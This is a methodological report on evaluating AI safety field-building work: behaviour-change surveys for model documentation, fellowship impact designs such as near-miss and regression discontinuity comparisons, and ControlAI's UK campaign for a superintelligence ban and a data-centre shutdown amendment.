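| Material incentives | A bonus for complete records | 2.47 | 38% |
| What others do | Figures on how many other teams keep records | 2.20 | 35% |
| Attitudes to the behaviour | A talk on why writing records is worthwhile | 2.09 | 34% |
| Specific skills | Practice at writing a record, with feedback | 1.99 | 33% |
| Reminders | An automatic message before release | 1.90 | 32% |
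| General attitudes | A campaign on the importance of AI safety | 1.35 | 25% |
| Institutional trust | Evidence that the auditor treats firms fairly | 1.27 | 24% |
| Knowledge | A lecture on what the records are for | 1.11 | 22% |
| Legal and administrative sanctions | A fine for missing records | 0.80 | 17% |

On these averages, a lecture would persuade 2 more teams in every 100, while making documentation easier would persuade 35 more. This difference should worry anyone whose programme mainly provides information.

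Few of the underlying studies are about anything similar to AI companies, so it would be a mistake to apply the exact figures to them. The averages also hide a lot of variation. Albarracín and colleagues count both small business loans and alcohol taxes as "access", but the loans had no effect on women's control of household spending, while the taxes had a very large effect on drinking. Yet they give a tax on pollution as an example of a sanction. They also say that vaccination mandates worked in many places during the COVID-19 pandemic. The low figure for sanctions is therefore a poor reason to give up on AI regulation.

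They also warn against choosing a target from correlations. Financial knowledge correlates with sensible financial behaviour at 0.29, but only at 0.09 when researchers measure the behaviour after the knowledge. Perhaps people learn about money by managing it. Likewise, engineers who know a lot about documentation may have learned by writing records, so lecturing their colleagues might achieve little.

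### Asking about capability, opportunity and motivation

COM-B's three conditions need separate questions, because a single "readiness" score would not show which one is missing. In *Acceptability, reliability, and validity of a brief measure*, Keyworth, Epton and colleagues (2020) developed a general questionnaire with one item for each of COM-B's six components. The items below adapt it for engineers who have to document a model. They omit physical capability, which rarely matters in office work. Engineers rate each item from 0 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree) or answer "don't know".

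| Condition | Survey item | Check against something other than opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological capability | "I know which changes to a model I need to record." | Give engineers a sample change and ask them to write the entry |
| Physical opportunity | "Before my last release, I had enough time and suitable software to update the documentation." | Look for hours set aside in the release schedule |
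| Social opportunity | "My team lead expected me to finish the documentation before my last release." | See whether it is on the release checklist |
| Reflective motivation | "I would postpone other work to finish the documentation." | Ask what they postponed last time |
| Automatic motivation | "I update the documentation without having to remind myself." | See whether updates follow each change or all come the night before release |

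The checks matter because people are poor judges of some of these conditions. When Keyworth and colleagues surveyed 1,387 British health professionals about encouraging patients to change their behaviour, 17 to 18 per cent gave themselves the highest possible score on each capability item. Training can't raise those scores, even if people learn from it. More than a fifth answered "don't know" to each opportunity item, and answers about physical opportunity were the least consistent when some respondents retook the survey a month later. Questionnaires are therefore weakest at measuring opportunity, the condition that training programmes most often neglect.

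The answers explained between 21 and 47 per cent of the variation in how often the professionals encouraged patients and how long they spent doing so. That is respectable for six questions, but the result came from a single survey and doesn't establish what caused what.

Other researchers have adapted the questionnaire in useful ways. *Are We Working (Too) Comfortably?*, a study of sitting while working from home, added a separate item on knowledge and gave examples of physical opportunity, such as time and equipment. *The daily enactment of behavior change techniques among physically active university students* asked about the previous 24 hours, so answers depended less on memory. Longer questionnaires aren't necessarily clearer. The 52-item one in *Assessing the effectiveness of the transformational coaching workshop using behavior change theory*, given before and after a workshop, counted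 "necessary knowledge and understanding" as a physical capability.

### When to ask

Participants are likely to be most enthusiastic on the last day of the programme. A third survey, after they have had several chances to act, is therefore more informative than the obvious ones before the programme and on its last day.

Rödlund, Toropova and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of change of a multifaceted implementation strategy*, show why. They randomly assigned 55 Swedish schools to two ways of introducing a guideline on preventing mental health problems among staff. In one group, a small team from each school attended a half-day meeting. In the other, the teams also had five workshops, made and tested small changes, and got help from someone in their municipality. The researchers surveyed the teams on capability and motivation straight after the meeting and three and nine months later, adding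 questions on opportunity from the third month. To measure the behaviour, they asked all school staff whether their school was following the guideline, and about 1,900 answered at the end.

In the schools that had only the meeting, scores for capability and motivation were lower after nine months than on the day. The fuller programme raised these scores and improved adherence to the guideline by about 2.8 points more than the meeting alone, on a scale that goes up to 50. Improved skills accounted for an estimated 41 per cent of this effect, clearer goals for 34 per cent and knowledge for 17 per cent. The researchers estimated each share separately, so the shares overlap and can't be added together. Belief in the guideline's benefits had no detectable role in the effect, probably because both groups already believed in them after the meeting.

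The design has two weaknesses that a programme could avoid or at least allow for. The researchers didn't measure the teams' capability or motivation before the meeting, so they couldn't tell how much the meeting had changed either. They also randomised the programme but not the skills, so something else that improved at the same time might explain part of the 41 per cent.

### When the behaviour does not follow

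Suppose a non-profit trains engineers, surveys them before and after, and checks the version history six months later. If the records haven't improved, or have improved for no obvious reason, the survey can help the non-profit decide where to look for an explanation.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Capability rose, opportunity didn't, and records didn't improve | Engineers know what to do but have no time or suitable software | Ask team leads to set aside hours before release |
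| Capability and opportunity rose, motivation didn't, and records didn't improve | Engineers gain nothing from doing it | Find out what the firm rewards |
| All three rose, and records didn't improve | Answers were too flattering, somebody else controls the decision, or no release has come up yet | Check the answers against schedules, and ask who can block the work |
| Self-rated capability fell | Engineers have discovered how much they had been leaving out | Use a practical test instead of a rating |
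| None of the three rose, but records improved | Something outside the programme may have changed, such as a customer's demands | Compare with teams that had no training |

Averages can hide the problem because the same person needs the skill, the time and the willingness. If 60 per cent of engineers meet each condition, the share who meet all three could be anything from 0 to 60 per cent. If the conditions are independent, it is about 22 per cent. The non-profit should therefore count the engineers who score well on all three and, with each engineer's consent, link her answers to her records.

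### People who do not answer

The previous examples assume that everyone answers the survey, which is rare. Suppose that 46 per cent of engineers reply and 78 per cent of them say they documented their last model. As in the National Research Council's drug survey, the limits come from assuming that none or all of the people who didn't reply did so:

Lowest = response rate × success rate among those who answered = 0.46 × 0.78 = 0.36

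Highest = lowest + share who did not answer = 0.36 + 0.54 = 0.90

The survey therefore shows only that between 36 and 90 per cent of engineers documented their last model, even if everyone who replied told the truth. The width of the range always equals the share who didn't answer, here 54 percentage points. Surveying ten times as many people at the same response rate wouldn't narrow it. At Kenya's 9 per cent response rate, the range would be 91 points wide.

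Comparing two surveys adds more uncertainty. If 46 per cent of engineers also answered before the training, and 30 per cent of them reported success, the true share among all engineers at that time was between 14 and 68 per cent. The change could be anything from a fall of 32 percentage points to a rise of 76.

An assumption can narrow the range if people are willing to defend it. Engineers who kept good records are probably more likely to answer, so it may be reasonable to assume that non-respondents did no better than respondents. That would lower the highest possible figure from 90 per cent to 78 per cent.

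It is usually better to check a random sample of the people who didn't answer. Suppose 46 out of 100 engineers reply, and 36 of them report success. The non-profit picks 18 of the other 54 at random, checks their version histories and finds that six documented their models. If a third of all 54 did the same, that adds 18 engineers, for a total of 54 per cent. Allowing for the small sample, the true figure is probably between about 43 and 68 per cent. The non-profit learns far more from these 18 checks than from another round of reminders that only the keenest engineers answer.

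### When people are rewarded for the measure

A measure that works well can stop working once money or reputation depends on it. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the Volkswagen case, regulators had measurements of real cars, not just opinions or promises, but the software had made the test unlike ordinary driving.

Documentation can have a milder form of the same problem. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) warns that developers may see model cards merely as marketing tools. If a funder rewarded firms for the number of cards they published, the firms could publish many more without telling an auditor anything useful, especially now that software can write most of the text.

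Suppose a non-profit offers a prize based on the share of releases that have documentation, and an auditor checks whether she can tell from each record how the firm built the model.

| | Before the prize | After the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 50 | 50 |
| Releases with documentation | 20 | 45 |
| Releases the auditor can follow | 15 | 16 |

The rewarded measure has more than doubled, but the thing the non-profit wanted has hardly changed. The non-profit can tell only because it had the auditor's figures from before the prize and kept collecting them afterwards. A second, unrewarded measure is therefore worth paying for, even if it covers only a small sample.

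The non-profit could instead award the prize on the auditor's judgement. Firms would then have a reason to write records that she can follow, but also to tailor them to her checklist, so it would help to change auditors and some of the questions each year. Survey answers can be distorted too, because engineers will give a high score for opportunity if they think a low one will embarrass their manager. Someone outside the firm should therefore collect the answers and report only totals.

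Firms can reasonably object to being judged by a standard they haven't been shown. The non-profit can publish what a good record must contain and say that it will check some records, as long as it picks the releases at random and doesn't say which ones until the firm has finished its documentation.

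## Testing a fellowship

Fellowships often report a placement rate, the share of former fellows who now work in the field. If someone checks it against public records and counts everyone who started, it is good evidence of what fellows did next, but much weaker evidence that the fellowship made a difference, because fellowships choose people who were likely to do well anyway.

### What 17 programmes publish

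Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes, including MATS, ERA, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. She was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of them. She estimates that at least $70 million has gone into programmes of this kind. She used AI to find each programme's published results, then checked every figure against the live web page.

| What Thomas-Walters looked for | Programmes that published it, out of 17 |
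|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort started | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind the results | 2 |
| Caveats about the method beside the main figure | 2 |

These counts cover only what programmes publish, so a programme with an excellent unpublished evaluation would still score zero. But applicants and small donors can rely only on published information, and some of the figures appear in odd places. LASR Labs, a research programme, claimed only in recruitment posts that 90 per cent of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship published its figure, 58 of 83 alumni, only in an appeal for donations.

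Thomas-Walters also noticed that the best-funded programmes tended to share the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only programme to have commissioned an outside assessment and published all of it. Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested that the camp did so because it had struggled to raise money, whereas better-funded programmes had little need of an assessment.

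The audit prompted at least one organisation to publish more. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps and wasn't among the 17, released an impact assessment it had written for a funding application. According to a member of its staff, the assessment gives a response rate, a full cost per outcome and an estimate for people who didn't reply. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before the alumni survey, though not before the courses. It has no comparison group yet but aims to have one for its next cohort.

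MATS had already published a good deal about how it selects fellows. MATS (2026) collects 31 analyses of applications, mentors' ratings and alumni's publications, and frankly lists their weaknesses. The analyses help in designing a test, but they don't establish whether fellows did better than they would have elsewhere. Kidd said MATS was working on an updated impact analysis.

PIBBSS's retrospective on its 2024 fellowship is more typical. PIBBSS says one biomedical researcher's move into AI safety had "high counterfactual value" but gives no evidence of what he would otherwise have done. It also reports that six of eight mentors rated the outcomes at least 7 out of 10. Funders can ask for a fuller version of the retrospective.

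### Asking fellows what they would have done

The estimate for the invented fellowship depended most on whether fellows would have entered the field anyway and whether employers would have found someone as good. Programmes that look into what fellows would have done without the fellowship usually just ask them.

An older MATS alumni survey, from about 2024, shows the limits of this. Of those who answered, 78 per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS combined the two answers, although "possibly" is a much weaker claim than "probably". Only 46 per cent of alumni replied, so by the earlier arithmetic the share among all alumni could be from 36 to 90 per cent.

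In the same research, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters thought this was possibly the most significant finding, since people who would do research unpaid are the most likely to have found another way into the field. The finding suggests that many alumni had reasons other than money for entering the field, but they may still have needed the fellowship, because a keen volunteer may need a mentor and a reference to get hired.

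The selection process makes this problem worse. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that the application records which AI safety courses and organisations applicants have been involved with, and for how long. It also scores how closely their ranking of AI risks matches a reference list. MATS has good reasons to want committed fellows, but people who are already committed are more likely to end up in AI safety whether or not MATS accepts them. The outside assessment of AI Safety Camp makes the same criticism of the camp's own headline figure. Since the camp attracts people who are already interested, some who seem to have made a sudden move into research may not have needed the camp to do so.

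It helps to have a record of what people intended beforehand. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* compares participants' later careers with their application forms. Of 342 people on the course, 18 worked on AI safety when they applied and 123 did later. Most of the 105 newcomers had already wanted to enter the field. Only 20 had expressed no interest in it, and BlueDot believes most of those 20 entered because of the course. At roughly £440 per student, the course cost about £1,400 per newcomer, or £7,500 if only those 20 are counted.

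This is better than asking for an opinion afterwards, but it could be wrong in either direction. Someone with no interest in AI safety in January 2022 might have developed one after ChatGPT came out that November. And some people with tentative plans to enter the field might never have acted on them without the course.

Alumni surveys are also weak evidence of how a fellowship works. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 what had helped them, 32 chose research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. But MATS concluded that connections and credentials dominated and that alumni named skills less often. Its careers table puts 94 per cent of the 18 respondents from one recent cohort at an AI safety organisation and 100 per cent at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models). Either the categories overlap or the table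 contains a mistake.

### Following the people who just missed out

Following the careers of rejected applicants is a better way to estimate what would have happened without the fellowship. Most of these programmes reject a large majority of applicants. Those who narrowly missed out also wanted a place and were nearly as strong as the fellows, so their careers are a reasonable guide to what the weakest fellows would have done if they had been rejected.

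A near-miss comparison has four steps:

1. Define the outcome and the date before anyone looks at the data. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision.
2. Select the applicants in a narrow band on each side of the admission line.
3. Find out what they are doing, using the same method for both groups. LinkedIn and conference proceedings are often enough, and whoever classifies the jobs should not know who got in.
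4. Compare the shares, counting everyone in the band, including people who turned down a place or dropped out.

A programme could easily run this test privately and publish the result only if it is flattering. It can make that harder by publicly posting its dated definitions and analysis plan, and promising to publish whatever it finds.

The nearest example comes from a programme outside the audit. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* covers a six-month course in 2022–23 for students and people early in their careers who wanted to do good, not specifically through AI. About 400 people applied. Impact Academy offered its top 30 rejected applicants a $20 gift card to answer a survey, and 14 did. Staff scored the expected career contributions of the fellows and the respondents. Someone looking for a junior job on one of the problems Impact Academy considered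 most important, for example, scored 10. The fellows scored 79 in total. The rejected applicants scored 46.5, about 40 per cent less, after Impact Academy scaled up their total to allow for the smaller group.

That gap is less impressive than it looks. The fellows' total of 79 covers 25 people, apparently including four who dropped out, while Impact Academy scaled the rejected applicants up to only 21. Per person, the gap is about 30 per cent. Only two of the 14 rejected applicants scored 10, and if one of the lowest scorers had also scored 10, the gap would have been under 10 per cent. The scorers also knew who had been a fellow, had much less information about the rejected applicants and described themselves as "obviously biased". When people judged their own careers, 92 per cent of fellows said they had changed course in a way that would do more good, compared with 71 per cent of rejected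 applicants.

The exercise was still worthwhile because it took few resources and showed what people do when a programme turns them down. Ten of the 14 did nothing similar, but four found an alternative, such as another fellowship or a local careers course. The comparison for a fellowship should therefore include the alternatives its applicants would have found.

### Regression discontinuity

Suppose a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. The figures in this example are invented. Even in a narrow band around 70, the admitted applicants have slightly higher scores than the rejected ones, and better applicants may find jobs more easily. A regression discontinuity design estimates how much of the difference in job outcomes is due to the score itself and removes it.

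| Score | Admitted? | In AI safety work after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | No | 26% |
| 65–69 | No | 30% |
| 70–74 | Yes | 45% |
| 75–79 | Yes | 49% |

If each band contains the same number of people, 47 per cent of all those admitted work in the field and 28 per cent of those rejected, a difference of 19 percentage points. The near-miss comparison uses only the two middle bands and gives 15 points. But on each side of the line the share rises by four points from one band to the next, so people with higher scores do better with or without the fellowship. Extending the lower trend up to the line gives 32 per cent, and extending the upper one down gives 43. The jump at the line is 11 points, which is the estimated effect of the fellowship. As an equation:

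Share in the field = a + b × (score − line) + c × admitted

Here "admitted" is 1 for people who got in and 0 for everyone else, and the line is at 69.5. In the example, a is 32, b is 0.8, and c, the effect of the fellowship, is 11. In practice, an evaluator would usually let the slope b differ on the two sides of the line.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt used this approach in 2018 to study early-career research grants in the Netherlands. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) reports that winners just above the funding line accumulated more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as applicants just below it. The reviewers had scored the two groups almost equally, so talent is unlikely to explain the gap. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* attributes it partly to winners having more resources for further applications and partly to losers no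 longer competing.

Some of the gap between winners and losers may arise because rejection harms the losers, rather than because the award helps the winners. A fellowship whose rejections drive good people away would look more effective in this kind of test. *Early-career setback and future career impact* examined American scientists who had narrowly won or lost a medical research grant. The narrow losers were more likely to disappear from the grant system, but those who persevered later outperformed the narrow winners. An evaluator who followed only people still in the field would have missed the losers who left.

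The choice of outcome also matters. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, which covers British applicants, found that winning a grant led to more research income later but made no other overall difference to academic output. However, women who won improved their citations more than women who did not. If former fellows mostly go on to win other fellowships, that could similarly reflect the advantage of having won before more than better work.

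The design works only if the line determines who gets a place. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 cohort. The roughly 600 with the highest combined scores could then apply to particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. The useful line is the one between offers and the waiting list on each mentor's ranking. The line at 600 has the advantages of a numerical score and hundreds of people on each side, but mentors almost never ranked anyone from the bottom of the 600, so crossing it barely changed a person's chance of a place. Older cohorts would be harder to study, because MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time in 2026.

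Luck probably plays a large part in selection near that line. In three earlier cohorts, information from the application explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. MATS summarises this as "at most" about 25 per cent, although the figure for one cohort was 34. These results mean that selection probably can't separate the last person admitted from the first person rejected. They don't mean that selection is useless, because these fellows had all passed the same selection and so resembled one another more than the whole pool of applicants did.

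The design requires candidates just above and just below the admission line to be similar, but the line doesn't have to be arbitrary. A member of ML4Good's staff objected that it isn't always arbitrary, because a programme may admit everyone who passes a fixed standard, whether that is 15 people or 25. The same person, who had rated hundreds of candidates, still expected little difference between the fifteenth and the sixteenth.

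Many rejected applicants also try again. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26 per cent of those who applied for summer 2026 had applied before. Removing people who later got in would take the most persistent applicants out of the comparison group, so it is better to keep them and adjust the result. If 90 per cent of people just above the line eventually attend and 20 per cent of those just below do, the line changes attendance by 70 percentage points. Dividing the 11-point difference in outcomes between the two groups by 0.7 then gives an effect of attending of about 16 points.

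### How many people a test needs

Suppose that 45 per cent of fellows and 30 per cent of similar rejected applicants would be working in the field after 18 months. The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (p − q)²

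Here p is 0.45, q is 0.30 and m is their average, 0.375, which gives 163 people in each group.

A discontinuity design needs a larger sample than a randomised trial because score and admission are correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. If r is the correlation between them, the sample has to be 1 ÷ (1 − r²) times as large. With the admission cutoff in the middle of the sample, that means about 2.75 times as many people if the scores follow a bell curve, and four times as many if they are evenly spread.

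| Fellows in the field, against 30% of rejected applicants | Per group, simple comparison | Per group, discontinuity design |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 356 | 980 to 1,420 |
| 45% | 163 | 450 to 650 |
| 50% | 93 | 260 to 370 |
| 60% | 42 | 120 to 170 |

Most cohorts are far too small for this. Thomas-Walters gives 12 to 16 people for LASR Labs and 30 for ARENA, another training programme. If a typical cohort has 15 people close to the line on each side, a simple comparison would need 11 cohorts and a discontinuity design between 30 and 44. Small programmes would therefore have to pool their data, as she recommends. Seventeen programmes running two cohorts a year would produce 34 a year, and past cohorts count too. However, pooling gives an average, which could hide one excellent programme among several useless ones.

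The larger programmes may be able to run a simple comparison alone. MATS could compare the 63 people on each cohort's waiting list with the 63 lowest-ranked people who got offers, and would have enough people after three cohorts. ML4Good reaches about 250 students a year, according to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. The lowest-ranked third of its students over two years would be about the right number, provided that enough applicants had narrowly missed a place.

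Results from very small groups should be reported with a range. For its retrospective on a 2024 extension programme, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 scholars about five months after the programme ended. If 11 of them had found work in the field, for example, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36 to 83 per cent. A comparison of 30 fellows with 30 rejected applicants might find a difference of 15 points in the fellows' favour, but the range would run from 9 points in the applicants' favour to 39 points in the fellows'. One commenter on the audit worried that people would read such a result as proof that a programme doesn't work. It wouldn't prove that, although it might reasonably shift a funder's opinion a little.

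### Would someone else have taken the post?

A near-miss comparison can't detect displacement and may make it look like success. If 100 fellows and 100 near-misses compete for the same 75 posts, and the fellows get 45 and the near-misses get 30, the fellowship seems to raise the chance of a job by 15 percentage points. But without the fellowship, each group might have got 37 or 38 posts, and employers would still have filled all 75. The fellowship would then have changed who got the jobs without adding anyone to the field. Even a perfect randomised trial among applicants would have this problem.

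How much a fellowship matters depends on whether the field is short of the people it produces. Thomas-Walters cites a review of hiring needs which estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. The review also suggests that the field is short of senior mentors, experienced operations staff, grantmakers and "fieldbuilders", who, for example, attract new people and run fellowships.

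In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and reached a similar conclusion. Organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones, so they hired only people who needed little supervision. Interviewees also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of it. In governance, the main gap was direct experience of government, which is hard to acquire from reading. These are impressions from a small sample with few governance interviews, but they are more credible because MATS is a training programme and has little to gain by reporting that junior people are hard to place.

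Experienced people don't find it easy to enter the field either. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience described the move as the most complicated career change they had made. A programme that helps such people into senior posts probably causes less displacement than one that trains another group of junior researchers, even if its placement rate is lower.

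Employers can provide much better evidence than fellows here. Thomas-Walters suggests asking a hiring manager, when she hires someone, who the other finalists were and what she would have done if that person hadn't applied.

| Hiring manager's answer | What it suggests about the placement |
|---|---|
| "We would have hired the runner-up, who was just as good" | Nearly complete displacement at this employer |
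| "We would have hired the runner-up, who would have needed a year of training" | The fellow adds roughly the difference between the two |
| "We would have advertised again" | The fellow saves several months of an empty post |
| "We created the post for her" | Little displacement, unless the money came from another post |

Following the runner-up would also be useful. If she takes another AI safety job, the field may still have gained someone, as long as she hasn't displaced somebody else there. The manager's answer will also be more reliable at the time of hiring than a year later, when she has grown fond of the person she chose. Among career programmes, Thomas-Walters found that only 80,000 Hours came close to this test. It noted that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate.

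Vacancy records can help to check what managers say. If an organisation fills its junior research posts in three weeks from hundreds of good applicants, another fellow adds little. If it advertises a senior post three times without success, someone who can fill it is valuable. Thomas-Walters had seen no public test of this kind.

A fellowship can also be useful to employers without adding anyone to the field. MATS's interviewees trusted direct experience of working with someone, or a colleague's recommendation, far more than credentials or interviews. A three-month fellowship provides some of that evidence. Some interviewees wanted four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many candidates. An evaluator could ask hiring managers what it would have cost to find the same person themselves. If screening is the main benefit, the programme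 should compare its costs with those of a recruitment agency.

### Getting permission to use the data

Programmes collected application scores to choose fellows, not to study applicants' careers. Thomas-Walters thinks the second use requires either fresh consent from past applicants or a documented assessment of "legitimate interests", a ground on which European and British law can allow an organisation to use personal data without consent. She also recommends replacing names with codes and reporting nothing about individuals.

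Asking rejected applicants for fresh consent is more respectful but can bias the result. Those who now work in AI safety are probably more willing to take part than those who left disappointed. The comparison group would then look more successful than it really is, and the fellowship less effective. This may also have happened at Impact Academy, where more than half of the rejected applicants didn't reply.

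Getting consent from future cohorts is much simpler, because the programme can put a consent box on the application form. The form should say that the answer won't affect selection. Kairos, another organisation in the audit, is building a shared, consent-based database of programme participants and job applicants, which could make pooling data easier.

### What programme leaders object to

Kidd's main objection was that MATS exists to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not necessarily to recruit people who would never have entered the field otherwise. In the older survey, 10 per cent of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months. This is a fair criticism of any test that counts only who has entered the field by a single date. But Thomas-Walters replied that speed is easy to measure, because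 an evaluator can compare how long fellows and near-misses took to find their first job. If fellows are ahead at 18 months and the near-misses have caught up by three years, the fellowship helped fellows enter the field sooner. People who expect AI to match human abilities within a few years will value that extra time highly.

He also pointed out that mentors choose the fellows. The mentors are unpaid, the best of them want only the best people, and MATS can't make them accept anyone else. That rules out some experiments, but a study of past applicants takes none of the mentors' time. Because mentors do the choosing, the evaluator has to work with many rankings instead of one score.

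Several commenters wanted a randomised trial, but Kidd resisted. He thinks AI will reach human level within a few years, so every cohort matters, and a trial could waste the time of mentors, who are scarcer than fellows. The results would also take 6 to 18 months. A possible compromise is a lottery among only those applicants whom the mentors consider about equal, with the rules announced beforehand. Applicants who lost could get a certificate saying they had reached the lottery, which would give them part of the credential. If selection near the line is as noisy as it appears from MATS's figures, the lottery would lower the quality of the cohort only slightly. But with 60 places and 60 losers in each lottery, it would still take three cohorts to reach 163 people in each group. For now, the retrospective study is the more sensible choice.

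The hardest objection to answer is that most of the impact may come from a few exceptional people. The ML4Good staff member guessed that the top three participants in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 together. At Impact Academy, about four fellows accounted for most of the total impact score. Such people were never close to rejection, so neither a near-miss comparison nor a lottery among equals includes them.

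Thomas-Walters replied that exceptional applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the fellowship may make more difference to borderline applicants. That is plausible but untested, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is a possible counterexample. Its leader, Marius Hobbhahn, has said that it would not exist without MATS. If he is right, this one case could outweigh anything a study of 300 borderline applicants might find. To check his claim, an evaluator could look for evidence from before he joined MATS, such as job offers, grant applications and earlier plans for an organisation. The near-miss result is most useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, and is a poor guide to whether the programme should exist at all.

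Finally, funders may already have better evidence than the public does. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS several times in great detail but never published the results. He agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable, but thought that too few people have both the evaluation skills and the knowledge of AI safety. Outsiders can't judge the quality of the private work or learn from it. A grantmaker also only has to decide which of the available grants is best, which it can do without knowing what any one programme caused.

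Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) gives some idea of the funder's standards for careers programmes, though it is not specific to AI. It describes a round of grants worth $13.1 million to 28 organisations, in areas that include global health, farm animals, climate and catastrophic risks. For most of the grants, staff modelled the expected return and got an average of about $5,500 of social benefit per dollar, an estimate they called early and uncertain. They also found that applicants monitored their outcomes in widely varying ways, and they are considering a project to set clearer standards. With monitoring this uneven, the modelled return can't be much better than a rough guess.

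One of the 28 grants funds the kind of measurement that the audit found missing. It will help the ODI Fellowship, which places early-career economists in the governments of poorer countries, measure its long-term effect on both the fellows and the institutions they join.

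## Testing a policy campaign

An evaluator can compare a fellowship's participants with applicants who just missed out. A campaign to change a country's law usually has no comparison group, because the country has only one parliament. The evaluator has to check which steps in the theory of change happened and then look for evidence of why.

ControlAI's British campaign is a good case because much of it is on the public record. ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Since late 2024, its staff have been meeting parliamentarians, explaining why they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and asking them to sign a statement.

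### From a cold email to an AI developer

A 2026 assessment co-written by lgonza, a member of a group that works with ControlAI, divides the campaign into five steps: cold outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action. These steps stop well short of the campaign's goal. ControlAI (2026) expects awareness to lead to national laws against superintelligence, then to a coalition of countries that enforces a ban with inspections and sanctions. The table extends this chain to the people who would have to stop building superintelligence.

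| Step | Who does what | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach | Parliamentarians who don't know ControlAI agree to meet its staff | More than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026 |
| Signature | Parliamentarians sign the statement | 125 signatories by 5 May 2026 |
| Public statement | Signatories speak publicly about extinction risk | 20 statements that lgonza attributes to the briefings |
| Parliamentary action | Members hold debates and propose laws | Two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026, an amendment in March and a bill in September |
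| Law | Ministers accept a proposal, or a majority votes for it | None: ministers declined the amendment and the bill |
| Enforcement | Officials monitor AI developers and act on breaches | None, since there is no law to enforce |
| Development | Companies stop working towards superintelligence | None that anyone could trace to the campaign |

The evidence therefore covers nothing beyond parliamentary action. Even if the law passed, firms might not obey it, and a British law wouldn't bind companies working in America or China.

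About 48.5 per cent of parliamentarians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. That is a high rate for a request from strangers, but people who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email. The 125 signatories make up about 9 per cent of all members of the British and devolved legislatures. Meetings also can't account for every signature. If each of 160 meetings was with one person who hadn't yet signed, a rate of 48.5 per cent would produce about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so presumably came by email or from people who had decided to sign before their meeting, whom lgonza leaves out of the rate.

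The number of signatures also bears on ControlAI's expectation that support would spread by itself. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, describes slow progress to the first ten supporters, steady growth to 40 or 50, and faster growth after that, as supporters introduced their colleagues. She wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". But the campaign seems to have passed 100 signatories around December 2025 and then gained about five a month until May, compared with nearly eight a month over the whole campaign. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the number at "more than 125" at the end of July. These figures don't show growth speeding up, though staff may have moved on from collecting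 signatures to working on legislation.

### What happened to the amendment

On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, tabled an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. About ten other MPs from three parties joined him, and ControlAI helped with the drafting. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the text. The amendment would have let ministers order a data centre, or an AI system running in it, to shut down if it posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and practise using it. Ministers would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence.

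MPs debated Sobel's amendment on 16 June. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, the minister replied that the bill already let the government give orders to regulated organisations when national security was at risk, for example to stop using an AI model and isolate it. Sobel asked for a meeting. The Commons passed the bill the same day without voting on the amendment.

The idea survived in other forms. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar "kill switch" when the bill reached the Lords, as TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports. In September Sobel introduced a separate bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A few days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it. The signatories included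 15 former ministers, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The government refused, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law without its support. Parliament set the bill's next debate for 13 November.

Ministers left some room for narrower measures. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that they were "exploring" targeted action on national security risks. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment to the cyber security bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent more of them.

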